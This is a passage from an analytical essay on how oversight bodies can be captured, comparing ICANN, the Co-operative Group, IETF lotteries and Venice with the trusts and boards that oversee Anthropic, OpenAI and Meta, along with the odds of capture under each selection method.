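The February 2026 selection shows how an insider can rise through these bodies. The electors chose Justine Chew, who was already a vice chair of the advisory committee. According to ICANN's *At-Large Board Member Selection Home* (2026), she had served two terms on that committee as a nominating committee appointee before her regional organisation selected her.

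Her career is consistent with the electors having honestly chosen the most experienced candidate. NicNames reports that members of the user community could question the candidates in writing and in person before the vote. Few directors in 2000 faced voters who knew their work so well. But internet users who disliked the result could not vote against it. They would first have to join a local group, gain influence in a region and help replace its electors. Because the 20 electors and the candidates come from much the same circle, insiders are far more likely to entrench themselves than outsiders are to take over.

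### The Co-operative Group

Britain's Co-operative Group, a consumer-owned business that runs supermarkets and funeral homes, used elected tiers on a much larger scale. Its roughly eight million members could vote for local area committees. These committees chose regional boards, which in turn chose most of the group's directors. Independent co-operative societies, which were also members, supplied five more.

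The group lost £2.5 billion in 2013, largely because of its bank. Paul Myners, a former government minister who had chaired several large companies, reviewed how the group was run. His *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (2014) found that the elected directors lacked the skills and experience to supervise the executives of such a large and complicated business.

The tiers help to explain why, because someone who wanted to become a director had to win the support of fellow committee members at each level, which could take years. The process favoured people with time, loyalty and many friends in the movement. A retired banker or experienced retailer who joined as an ordinary customer could not ask the members directly for their votes.

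This was entrenchment without a hostile takeover. No outside company filled the area committees with its employees, and the independent societies had too few directors to control the board alone. The societies had their own interests because they bought goods through the group, but the more serious problem was that the board was too weak to restrain its executives. When a board is this weak, executives can gain control of decisions without influencing any election.

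The case also counts against the idea that indirect election produces better-informed directors. Each set of electors knew the candidates well, but knowing them was a poor substitute for testing whether they could oversee a bank. The tiers do not deserve all the blame for the loss, since professional managers made many of the decisions that led to it, and companies with conventional boards have failed just as badly. But the tiers did make it hard for members to bring in more capable directors.

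Myners proposed a smaller board of independent directors and executives, with a separate council to represent the members. Some of the independent societies resisted, and the rules adopted in August 2014 were a compromise. Independent directors gained a majority on a board of 11, alongside two executives and three directors nominated by members. A council of 100 would hold the board to account but would no longer choose it.

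The group removed the tiers between members and directors and gave members a direct vote on directors, on the principle of one member, one vote. But a committee screens the candidates for the three member seats, so whoever controlled that committee could still decide which names the members saw.

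## Safeguards that change the comparison

A founder who has chosen direct or two-tier election can add rules that make capture harder. Most of these rules block only one way of capturing the board, and a few create a new way that is easier than the one they block.

### Larger councils and pledged electors

A larger council hardly changes the share of the vote a faction needs, but it makes a majority of councillors harder to buy. Suppose a faction holds a third of the seats and tries to buy enough other councillors for a majority. It needs four more on a council of 18, and 17 more on a council of 99. If each councillor it approaches has a 5 per cent chance of reporting the offer, the faction escapes notice 81 per cent of the time on the small council and 42 per cent on the large one.

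The drawback is a longer search for candidates. An organisation that struggles to fill 18 seats will leave many of 99 seats uncontested, and a faction could take them.

Berman and colleagues suggested a slate pledge that would bind each councillor to vote for nine named directors on the council's first ballot. A company could no longer elect a harmless-looking councillor and tell him afterwards whom to support. Berman and colleagues also hoped that groups would assemble slates balanced enough to attract wide support.

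But the pledge would bind councillors only on the first ballot. If no slate had a majority, they could then start trading votes, in the close contests where a few votes matter most. Binding them on every ballot would risk deadlock. If one slate did have a majority, the council would only confirm the members' choice, without the deliberation that justified having a council. A faction with 52.6 per cent of a proportional vote would still take all nine seats. Some of the people Berman and colleagues consulted added that a slate printed on the ballot would give a captor's recruits their voting instructions.

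### Seats reserved for chambers

ICANN's Membership Advisory Committee and the Berkman Center recorded a suggestion that national interests, companies and individuals should each form a separate class of members. Each class, or chamber, would contain rivals who would watch one another. If a company packed the corporate chamber, its competitors would be the first to worry, and they would have the motive and knowledge to object. Chambers also limit capture in the same way districts do, because members recruited into one chamber can fill only that chamber's seats.

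Dividing voters into chambers that elect their own directors makes capture easier when a chamber is small. For example, a nine-member board might have three seats each for chambers of 50 AI companies, 200 civil society organisations and 5,000 individual users. If everyone votes and the largest group in each chamber fills all its seats, 26 companies and 101 organisations can choose six directors. That is 127 of 5,250 voters, or 2.4 per cent. A company may need to persuade few real members if it can register its subsidiaries or pay for friendly associations to join.

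Giving larger organisations more votes would make tiny ones less useful to a faction. But the advisory committee and the Berkman Center pointed out that someone would then have to check each organisation's size, and that organisations would be tempted to inflate their membership rolls. They also knew of cases where one person had posed as an entire local chapter to try to take over an organisation's policy.

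Another possible safeguard is to require every director to win a majority in all three chambers. The 26 companies could not then elect a director on their own, but they could veto any candidate they feared, even though the board exists to supervise them. Founders also have to decide which groups deserve a chamber, and even some supporters of the idea told Berman and colleagues that they saw no fair way to do it.

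### Waiting periods and staggered terms

A waiting period stops new members from voting until they have belonged for a set time. It guards against a late rush of recruits and gives officials time to look for false names. Berman and colleagues opposed membership fees but supported early registration for this reason. They also thought requiring members to re-register each year was less objectionable than charging them.

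An eight-month wait between joining and voting would have excluded everyone recruited in the Japanese membership drive of 2000, but also every other ICANN member, because registration opened only about seven months before voting began. A new organisation therefore can't rely on a long wait at its first election, when its membership is smallest and least settled.

A waiting period for new members favours whoever plans furthest ahead. A company that expects a hostile ruling in two years can enrol its employees now, while the people the ruling would protect may not hear of the board until the dispute reaches the news. Annual registration has a similar bias, because an organiser can remind recruits to renew, while ordinary members may forget. A waiting period is most useful when the organisation also publishes its membership figures, so that rivals can see a surge in time to respond.

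With staggered terms, a faction must win more than one election to control the board. If three of nine directors leave each year, a faction that wins every direct election has three seats after one year and a majority of six after two. Under two-tier election, staggering the council's terms as well adds a year. If six of the council's 18 members change annually, the faction holds six council seats in the first year and can't outvote the others. In the second year it holds 12 and chooses three directors, and in the third it chooses three more, which gives it a majority of the board.

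Recovery is slower for the same reason. If the members turn against a faction that holds every seat, they can win back a majority of the board in two years by direct election, but they need three if they have to replace the council first. Staggering the terms at both tiers gives honest members more warning of a capture but also makes it slower to reverse. Winning back the board in the third year helps little if the captured board can approve an irreversible decision in the first.

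### Electors drawn by lot

A faction can't bribe or threaten electors in advance if nobody knows who they will be. Berman and colleagues thought choosing electors at random from the membership would almost remove the risk of capture, though few members would have time to serve and the slim chance of being chosen would give people little reason to join. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) avoids both problems by drawing only from volunteers who already take part in its work.

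A nominating committee chooses most of the IETF's leaders. *NomCom 2026–2027* (IETF, 2026) lists 14 posts for the current committee to fill. Seven are on the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves technical standards, six are on the Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the internet's overall design, and one is a trustee's position.

*IAB, IESG, IETF Trust, and IETF LLC Selection, Confirmation, and Recall Process*, by Kucherawy, Hinden and Livingood, gives the IETF's nominating committee ten voting members and a chair who has no vote on candidates. People who sit on the bodies it fills can't volunteer for the committee. It proposes one candidate for each post, and another body must confirm the choice. For instance, the Internet Architecture Board reviews candidates for the steering group. So even a captured committee could not install its candidates alone, although a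 confirming body can only reject a name and ask for another.

*Nominating Committee Eligibility* (Duke, 2023) describes the current rules. Volunteers can qualify if they have attended three of the last five IETF meetings, in person or online, have been chair or secretary of a working group in the past three years, or have written or edited at least two IETF documents in the past five years.

The draw is a calculation that anyone can repeat. The chair publishes a numbered list of volunteers and announces which public lotteries will supply the random numbers. After those lotteries, the chair joins the winning numbers into a string and runs it through a hash function, a formula that turns any text into an unpredictable but reproducible number. The chair then divides the result by the number of names on the list, and the remainder determines which volunteer is chosen first. The chair repeats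 the calculation with a slightly different string for each further place.

Someone who knew the winning lottery numbers while the list of volunteers was still open could change the result by adding or removing a name. IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Volunteer Selection Process* (2025) records that, after complaints about this in 2025, the chair moved every lottery to a date after the deadline for challenging the list. Under the rules in IETF's *NomCom 2025-2026 Announcement of Eligible Volunteers* (2025), a volunteer who turned out to be ineligible stayed on the list and the chair skipped that person if the draw picked them, because deleting the name would have renumbered everyone below it.

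### The odds for a faction

If a faction supplies 30 per cent of a large pool, the chance that it gets exactly *i* of the ten places is C(10, *i*) × 0.3ⁱ × 0.7¹⁰⁻ⁱ. Adding this up for six to ten places gives a 4.7 per cent chance that the faction gets at least six. The table shows how this chance rises as the faction adds its own volunteers to a pool of 300 independent ones. The figures do not account for the limit on volunteers from one employer.

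| Faction's share of the pool | Volunteers it supplies | Chance of six or more places | Chance of seven or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75 | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 129 | 4.7% | 1.1% |
| 40% | 200 | 16.6% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 300 | 37.7% | 17.2% |
| 60% | 450 | 63.3% | 38.2% |
| 70% | 700 | 85.0% | 65.0% |

Six places may not be enough to control the board, because the chair sets the voting rule. Duke thinks seven members acting together could almost certainly get their way, since seven is a quorum. He also calculates that a faction needs 365 volunteers against 300 others to have an even chance of getting six places. He calls this roughly 60 per cent of the pool, but 365 out of 665 is about 55 per cent.

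With a lottery, a group's chance of winning a majority therefore rises gradually with its size, without the sharp thresholds of an election. In a winner-take-all election, a united 55 per cent is certain to win, and a united 30 per cent loses if its opponents agree on their candidates. In the draw, a group with 55 per cent of the pool has about an even chance of a majority, and one with 30 per cent succeeds about once in 21 attempts. A faction that held 30 per cent of the pool every year would have a 38 per cent chance of winning a majority at least once in ten years.

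Staggered terms are much more valuable when committees are chosen by draw than in an election. Each committee reviews only about half the seats on the two main bodies, so a faction would usually need to win two draws in a row to choose a whole body. For a faction with 30 per cent of the pool, the chance of winning both draws in any given pair of years is 0.2 per cent. In an election, a faction that wins once will probably have the votes to win the next time.

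Flooding the pool with volunteers now costs less. Each volunteer used to need three trips of about five days. Now they can qualify by logging in to one session at each of three online meetings, which can be free. Duke argues that easier entry also brings in more honest volunteers, and that three meetings still take at least eight months, long enough for someone to notice hundreds of strangers. But one person can now attend under several names and enter the draw several times, which Duke admits is harder to detect than a conspiracy.

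### The limit on each employer

No more than two of the ten voting members of the IETF's nominating committee (NomCom) may have the same main employer. This limit changed who was selected in July 2026. The IETF's *NomCom 2026-2027 Confirmed 10/10 Volunteers* (2026) shows that the draw from 168 names put four people from Huawei companies in the first ten places. The chair kept two of them, skipped the other two and continued down the list, where a fifth Huawei employee was eleventh.

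If only a tenth of the people on the list had worked for Huawei, the first ten drawn would have included four or more of its employees about 1 per cent of the time, so its share was probably a good deal larger. A big equipment maker employs many people who work on standards, so this isn't evidence of a plot. But an ordinary draw can give one company 40 per cent of the votes, and the limit halves that share without anyone having to prove bad intent.

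A faction needs at least three organisations to win six places under the limit. Duke estimates that the three would need 771 volunteers in total to have an even chance against 300 independent volunteers. His figure looks too high, because the chair skips surplus names and keeps drawing, which gives each organisation more chances to fill its two places. A calculation that follows this procedure gives about 570, which is still more than one and a half times the number a faction would need without the limit.

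The weak point is the meaning of "employer". A company could fund people who work elsewhere, or tell volunteers to give a false affiliation. The IETF publishes affiliations so that others can question them, but it doesn't routinely check them. Kucherawy and colleagues say that the community relies on participants' honesty instead of a precise definition. Under their rules, the committee also can't recall a member for changing jobs during the term, even if the change leaves three members working for the same company.

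A limit on employers also balances the committee only by employer. A random draw tends to reproduce any imbalance among the volunteers, and Knodel (2026) points out that the limit does nothing about gender.

### Venice's alternating lotteries and votes

Venice combined lotteries with elections to choose its doge, the head of state, from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. The process began in the Great Council, the assembly of the city's nobles, and went through ten steps:

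1. A lottery picked 30 members of the Great Council.
2. A second lottery cut the 30 to nine.
3. The nine elected 40 people.
4. A lottery cut the 40 to 12.
5. The 12 elected 25.
6. A lottery cut the 25 to nine.
7. The nine elected 45.
8. A lottery cut the 45 to 11.
9. The 11 elected 41.
10. The 41 elected the doge.

The votes required large majorities. A person needed seven votes from a group of nine, nine from a group of 11 or 12, and 25 from the final group of 41.

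Those majorities provided much of the protection against a faction. A faction with 30 per cent of the Great Council would get five or more of the first nine places 9.9 per cent of the time, but seven or more only 0.4 per cent of the time. But three of the nine could refuse any name, and the same faction would have at least three places 54 per cent of the time, so it could often force a compromise even though it could seldom dictate the choice.

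Some of the steps did not change a faction's odds. Drawing 30 people and then nine of those gives everyone the same chance as drawing nine at once. If a faction won seven of the first nine places, the later lotteries could not stop it, because it could keep everyone but its allies out of the group of 40, and each later draw would then choose among allies. The repeated lotteries were more useful against bribery, since nobody could tell at the start which 41 people would make the final choice.

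The computer scientists Miranda Mowbray and Dieter Gollmann formally analysed the Venetian procedure in *Electing the Doge of Venice* (2007). They found that it favoured popular candidates, gave minorities some chance, and offered some resistance to corruption. A simpler procedure had very similar properties, and they suggested that part of the Venetian procedure's complexity was there to reassure onlookers. An oversight board could copy the useful part with one lottery, a vote that needs a large majority, and a second lottery that keeps the final electors unknown until the last moment.

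### A lottery for AI ethics boards

In *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, Conti and Seele propose filling AI ethics boards through "qualified informed lotteries". They are responding to complaints that companies use such boards as a façade, and they criticize earlier remedies for relying on experts and top-down decisions. Their two-step model combines random selection of board members with deliberation among stakeholders, like that of a citizens' assembly. They expect it to reduce the industry's influence and give the public more say.

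A lottery would stop a company from handpicking sympathetic members, which is the easiest way to capture a board that it appoints. But whoever decides who is qualified for the lottery could still bias the draw. If 60 per cent of a large pool of AI specialists depended on industry money, a seven-member board drawn from it would have a majority who did 71 per cent of the time. A pool of ordinary citizens would avoid that imbalance, but its members would depend more on whoever briefed them.

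Random selection also does not give a board power. A company could accept a well-chosen board and then ignore its advice, withhold documents or close it down.

### Removing a captured board

Someone has to be able to dismiss the directors if every other safeguard fails. In a two-tier system, if that power belongs to the council that chose them, a faction that captured the board through the council will also control removals. Requiring a large majority makes this worse. If it takes 12 of 18 councillors to dismiss a director, seven can prevent it, and a faction is sure of seven with just under 37 per cent of a proportional vote. Letting the members vote to dismiss directors avoids this problem, but if turnout is low, an organised minority could remove honest directors.

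At the IETF, the committee that appoints a leader does not decide whether to remove them. According to Kucherawy and colleagues, 20 people who qualify for the nominating committee can petition to recall a leader, but no more than two of them may share an employer. A new committee, chosen by a draw that excludes the leader and the petitioners, then investigates and can remove the leader if three quarters of those voting agree.

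If all ten members vote, removing someone takes eight votes, so three members can block a removal but one company, limited to two places, can't. A faction spread across several employers with 30 per cent of the pool would get three or more places about 62 per cent of the time, enough to protect a leader from removal. It would get the six or more places needed to appoint a leader only 4.7 per cent of the time.

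ICANN had no comparable outside check on its directors until 2016, when it created the Empowered Community as the American government gave up its formal role in overseeing the internet's naming system. The community's five members are the supporting organisations for addresses, generic domains and national domains, and the advisory committees for individual users and governments. Together they formally designate every director except the president. This arrangement relies on the distinction in California law that ICANN's staff studied in 1999. Under that law, a body that designates directors can have the power to remove them without being a statutory member.

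Under ICANN's bylaws, the threshold for removing a director depends on who chose them. To remove one of the eight directors chosen by the nominating committee, one of five community groups must bring a petition and a second must back it. After a public forum, at least three of the five groups must support the removal and no more than one may object. Removing a director chosen by one of the groups requires three quarters of that group to agree. Removing the whole board, except the president, requires the support of four of the five groups.

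A faction that controlled one supporting organisation could therefore protect the directors that organisation had chosen, unless the other four groups were willing to dismiss the entire board. The nominating committee has no vote on removing the directors it selected, which is an improvement on leaving removal to the electors, but the groups that appoint its members do have a vote. The user committee and the generic domain constituencies appoint 12 of the nominating committee's 15 voting members, and objections from their two groups are enough to save a director. Anyone who captured both groups could choose the nominating committee's directors and keep them in office, unless the groups' own members revolted.

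The directors can't abolish these rules alone, because changes to the most important bylaws need approval from both the community and three quarters of the board. The community first used its powers in 2017, when it approved a change in which board committee handles complaints about ICANN's decisions. In its first eight years, the community removed no director and never recalled the board. The threat of removal may have restrained the directors, or the groups may have thought the thresholds were too high to try.

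## Who chooses the overseers of AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have each created a body meant to hold the company to goals other than profit, and none of these bodies answers to a membership. At Anthropic and OpenAI, a small upper tier chooses directors, much as ICANN's council would have done, but no members elect that tier. Recruiting supporters would therefore give an organiser no votes, but winning over three people in Anthropic's upper tier could be enough to choose most of its directors.

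### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects against shareholders' profits. But shareholders in such a corporation can still elect, remove and sue directors, so in 2023 Anthropic gave some of that power to a trust. The trustees hold special Class T shares that let them elect a number of directors that rises over time (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). They can now elect four of the seven directors, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026).

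Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search, according to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trustees have no financial interest in the company, serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. According to a later Anthropic announcement, they select new trustees "in consultation with Anthropic", so the company still has a say in who oversees it, although the trustees cast the votes.

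If a simple majority is enough, three of five trustees can elect four directors and so decide who controls the board. They can also decline to re-elect the other two trustees, so a faction of three could hold all five seats within a year. No members outside the Trust could vote to stop it.

Vacancies further reduce the number of votes needed for control. The Trust is meant to have five trustees, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, but it has worked with fewer. Two of the first five, Jason Matheny and Paul Christiano, had left by the time it chose the software executive Jay Kreps as a director in May 2024. With three trustees in office, two votes are enough. Two trustees who were in the minority on a full Trust could therefore become the majority if two of the other three resigned, and then fill both vacancies with allies.

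The Trust's formal power is limited to choosing directors. It can't dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company*, says that the Trust can delay or stop the release of a model. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy, which is hard to reconcile with Tangermann's claim. To force a delay, the trustees would have to persuade the board or replace directors until it agreed. If the three other directors were opposed, all four directors chosen by the Trust would have to vote for the delay.

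### How the rules changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The rules Anthropic wrote for the share sale changed who could control the company but did not replace any trustees.

In 2023, Anthropic gave its newer investors a board seat of their own. Its seven co-founders now jointly control Founder LLC, which holds one special Class F share. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, this share carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on general matters, including the election of the directors whom the Trust doesn't choose, and a majority of the seven decides how to vote it. Four founders can therefore fill the three seats the Trust doesn't control, whatever the public shareholders want. If the founders can't agree, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary shares, as Popular AI explains.

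The special share disappears only after most of the founders have left Founder LLC. Once the LLC has had fewer than three founders for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, and the share ends after that transition, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. While exactly three founders remain, two people can direct 50.1 per cent of the vote.

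The rules for ending the Trust also changed. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could alter the Trust without the trustees' consent, and the required share rose as the Trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the details were unclear and that Anthropic had not shown the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. According to NPR, dissolving the Trust now requires the agreement of all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights. Investors can therefore no longer dissolve it alone, and any one co-founder can block its dissolution, but the trustees still cannot.

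Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to delay a model, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and neutralise their rights. Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. Both accounts treat the employees as necessary, which suggests that the founders' special share doesn't count towards the shareholder majority. If it did, its 50.1 per cent would be enough on its own.

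Unanimity among these seven people may be less demanding than it sounds, because they left OpenAI together in 2020, two of them are brother and sister, and The Straits Times describes a bloc that has stayed united ever since. The rule protects the Trust well against outside investors but less well against the founders.

Anthropic used the Trust's power to loosen another safeguard, Nasdaq's rule that listed companies must normally have an independent nominating committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is exempt as a "controlled company" because the Trust controls most of the board, and that it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The trustees still have the final vote on their own four directors.

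### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also has two tiers. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation controls the business, OpenAI Group, and appoints all of the business's directors. The Foundation's board chooses its own new members. In June 2026 it had eight directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. If all eight voted and a majority decided, five people could choose a new Foundation director or the whole board of the business.

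A second tier can check the first only if different people sit on it, but the next appointments put the same people on both. In July 2026, the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, who runs the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs the financial company BNY, had joined both its own board and the board of the business. Unless conflict rules require them to step aside, they can vote as Foundation directors on whether to keep themselves as directors of the business. Altman also has a vote on who supervises him.

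Not For Private Gain's *November update*, a critical assessment of the restructuring that OpenAI completed in 2025, says the OpenAI Foundation has the sole right to appoint the business's directors but shares the right to remove them. Someone else can therefore remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, but can't choose the replacement. The update also says the Foundation can halt the release of a model, a direct power that Anthropic's trustees lack. This power makes the Foundation a stronger overseer, but it also gives a small group more reason to capture it.

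Governments also have some influence. OpenAI completed its restructuring after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general don't appoint any overseers, but they could press for changes to the rules for appointing them.

OpenAI has shown that control over appointments may not be enough. In November 2023, the non-profit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the company's roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave, and Altman returned within days. A new board was "almost certainly" a condition of his return, according to Laird (2023) in *New OpenAI Board Confirmed by Sam Altman with One Big Surprise*, which also reported that Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, would get a non-voting seat. Of the directors who had dismissed Altman,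 only Adam D'Angelo stayed. Altman rejoined the board in 2024, along with three new directors, according to NTD's *Sam Altman returns to OpenAI’s board of directors amid reshuffle*.

Nobody had enrolled members or broken an election rule. The old directors had the legal right to stay, but the business could not run without the people who opposed them. Whether this was capture depends on how much of a stake those people are thought to have had in the decision. Employees had good reason to want a say in a decision that threatened their company, and the board had explained it badly. But the chief executive also rejoined the board that oversees him, after most of the directors who had tried to remove him had left. Having only five or six members makes a board easier to pressure into giving way, as well as easier to win by votes.

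### Meta's Oversight Board and the White House accord

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what people may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its wider policy recommendations do not. It has no say over Meta's directors and can't stop the company from releasing an AI model, so capturing it would give a group much less power than capturing Anthropic's Trust.

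Under the board's 2019 charter, the company appoints the trustees who manage the board's money. It also picked the first four co-chairs, and in 2020 they and the company chose the other 16 of the first 20 members. Since then, a committee of sitting members has selected candidates, and the trustees have formally appointed them. The charter does not fix the committee's size, so it does not set how many votes decide an appointment.

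The charter of Meta's Oversight Board protects members once they are in office. Trustees can remove them for breaking the code of conduct but not for how they decide a case. Meta, a majority of the trustees and a majority of the board must all agree to amend the charter, so Meta can't change it alone. Meta has more power over the board through its funding, which the board depends on.

Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of September 2026, which would add overseers inside the companies. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement that covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord.

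A company's directors normally appoint the committees of their own board, and a company normally hires its own auditor. If the signatories follow this practice, the new overseers will be no more independent than the directors who select them. An auditor who depends on the company for the next contract also has a reason to avoid upsetting it, unless someone outside the company chooses the auditor. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry a majority of the votes, so he ultimately decides who the directors are. Anthropic already has a safety and risk committee with two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The Trust appointed Narasimhan to the board in April 2026, so the trustees' choice of directors affects who can serve on this committee.

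### How many people decide

The table assumes decisions by simple majority and full turnout. The last row also assumes that the signatories follow normal corporate practice.

| Overseers | Who chooses them | Votes that decide | Main routes to capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trustees | The sitting trustees, in consultation with the company | 3 of 5 | Sitting trustees; advice from management; founders and shareholders through a rule change |
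| Four of Anthropic's seven directors | The trustees | 3 of 5 | The same |
| Anthropic's other three directors | The co-founders, through their special share | 4 of 7 | Founders |
| OpenAI Foundation's directors | The sitting directors | 5 of 8 in June 2026 | Sitting directors; management; pressure from staff and investors |
| OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation's directors | 5 of 8 in June 2026 | The same |
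| Meta's Oversight Board | A committee of sitting members, then the trustees | No fixed number | Sitting members; Meta, through the trustees and the money |
| Board committees and auditors under the White House accord | Each company's directors | A majority of each board | Management; controlling shareholders; government pressure |

These numbers are tiny even compared with the 66 votes that would have won ICANN's African seat in 2000. But comparing the numbers alone understates how easily a faction could capture an election, because it could have found those 66 voters anywhere in the region and enrolled them for free, whereas nobody can enrol a trustee. To capture the Trust, a faction would have to change the minds of particular people who are hard to bribe, wait for vacancies, or persuade the founders and shareholders to abolish it.

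The remaining dangers therefore come mostly from people close to the company. Judging by older bodies such as ICANN's nominating committee, insiders will probably tend to choose people they know, even if they have no plan to take control. At an AI company, the insiders also include the managers whose decisions the overseers are supposed to question.

### The case for keeping members out

An unelected body can choose its members for what they know. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment to the Trust of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had been a justice of California's supreme court and led a foreign policy institute. It seems unlikely that he would campaign for votes among chatbot users, or that many of them would read about his record if he did.

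Insulation also makes it easier for overseers to consider long-term effects. Delaying a new model might cost a company billions this quarter but prevent an accident two years later. Legal experts told NPR that the demands of a stock market listing could cloud such decisions, because a delay can lower the share price. Trustees are better placed to accept that loss if they own no shares and don't face voters angry about a missing product.

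The strongest reason not to open an AI company's electorate to everyone is the risk of a campaign to capture it. Anthropic was worth about 1.5 trillion dollars when it listed, and a rival company or a government could gain a great deal from choosing even a few of its directors. Japanese companies recruited tens of thousands of members for a seat on ICANN's board that was worth far less. With open membership, a comparable campaign would be cheap for anyone with billions at stake.

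But all of this depends on the insulated people being sound. Ann Lipton, a law professor at the University of Colorado, told The Verge that the Trust and the founders hold the real power at Anthropic, and that outsiders can only choose whether to trust them to balance society's interests, according to Tangermann. If that trust is misplaced, no outsider has a vote to correct the mistake. The trustees' one-year terms don't help, because the trustees themselves decide whose terms to renew.

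### Giving employees a vote

Employees are the most practical electorate. The company already knows who they are, and some of them will learn about a dangerous model before any trustee does. Anthropic's Class E shares are a small step in this direction, since they give employees votes on a few special matters. According to Zvi, these votes are distributed almost entirely in proportion to the shares each employee has pledged to charity, rather than equally among employees.

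Employees would protect the public poorly on questions where safety costs money. NPR puts the combined holdings of Anthropic's 5,300 employees at 232 billion dollars, an average of about 44 million each. The Trust's founders excluded anyone with a financial interest, and letting employees vote would bring that interest back in. Managers would also choose the voters, because they decide whom to hire and dismiss. In 2023, OpenAI's employees almost unanimously supported the chief executive.

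The Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras has developed the best-known proposal for sharing power between workers and investors. In *Firms as Political Entities* (2017), she argues that workers invest their labour in a company just as shareholders invest their capital, so both groups should govern it. She would replace the single board with two chambers, one representing the investors and one elected by the workers. Executives would need majority support in both.

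At Anthropic, four founders can currently fill three board seats on their own. They could still dominate the investors' chamber if their special share kept its weight there, but also needing a majority in a chamber elected by thousands of employees would be a real check on them.

Ferreras's proposal would do less for people outside the company than for its workers. It addresses the power of investors over workers, but the main reason to oversee an AI company is the harm it could do to people who are neither. The investors' and workers' chambers might both gain from releasing a model early. A third chamber for users or the public could object, but it would also give a faction one more veto to capture.

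### Letting users or the public choose

Users and the public have a better claim to represent the people AI affects, but an open vote among them would bring back the problem of mass enrolment. Letting them elect only a minority of the trustees, by proportional vote, would limit the damage. Suppose users elected two of Anthropic's five trustees this way and the other three kept choosing their own successors. A faction with just over a third of the vote would be sure of one trustee, and one with just over two thirds would be sure of both. Neither faction could control the Trust without help from at least one of the other three trustees. The elected trustees could still ask questions and share with their voters whatever they were allowed to disclose.

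An electorate could also have a narrower job, such as approving any plan to dissolve the Trust or change how it chooses trustees. Members would elect nobody, so a campaign that enrolled supporters could not win seats and could only preserve the existing rules. The founders and shareholders would need the members' approval for changes they can now make without it. However, a badly designed trust would be harder to repair. A captured trust would also be harder to abolish, so the members would need some way to start a removal themselves.

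### Who would count as a member

Under any of these plans, someone must first define who counts as a member, and that definition may decide the result before anyone votes. If the members are employees, the founders would have to decide whether to include contractors, such as data labelers paid by outside firms. Excluding contractors would leave out many of the lowest-paid people who work on the models, but including them would let a company add voters by signing a contract with a friendly supplier.

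Users are harder to define. A business may pay for 50,000 accounts, and the AI company would have to decide whether to give that business one vote, 50,000 votes controlled by its managers, or 50,000 secret ballots for its staff. Limiting the vote to paying customers would exclude free users and, like the membership fee once proposed for ICANN, favour rich organisations. If free accounts could vote, one person could open many to get extra votes. Checking identities would reduce that problem, but the company, or somebody it trusted, would have to collect documents from people in countries where handing them over could be dangerous.

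Many of the people with the most at stake use no AI product. A worker who loses a job to AI or a hospital patient whose records an AI agent leaks may have no account with the company responsible. If the electorate is meant to include them, the company can't use its customer list as the voter roll, and somebody has to decide which countries' residents may vote and whether each country's votes should have equal weight.

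The company should not decide alone who can vote for its overseers, because that would give it indirect influence over who oversees it. It would also need to fix the list of members well before each vote and give someone independent the power to check it. Above all, the members or an outside authority should have to approve any later change to the definition of a member. Otherwise, managers who expected to lose a vote could change who was entitled to take part.

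## Public and international AI panels

The United Nations and the European Union have both set up panels of AI experts without having to define a voting membership. Individuals or organisations apply, officials choose among them, and in the UN's case governments vote on the officials' list. A faction can't enrol voters for such a panel, so it would have to influence either the officials who make the selection or the people they select.

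These panels have much less power than a company's directors. They assess risks and give advice, but they can't stop anyone from releasing a model. A captured panel could still play down a danger, and governments with few experts of their own might believe the panel.

### How the UN chose its panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They write an annual report on the opportunities, risks and effects of non-military AI. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that founded the panel, required the Secretary-General to hold an open call and recommend 40 names. The General Assembly, where each of 193 states has one vote, would then appoint them.

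Anyone except UN staff could apply. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for a form and a CV of at most three pages, and offered no pay. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments could also nominate people, and the Secretary-General had to give their nominations "due consideration" but did not have to accept any.

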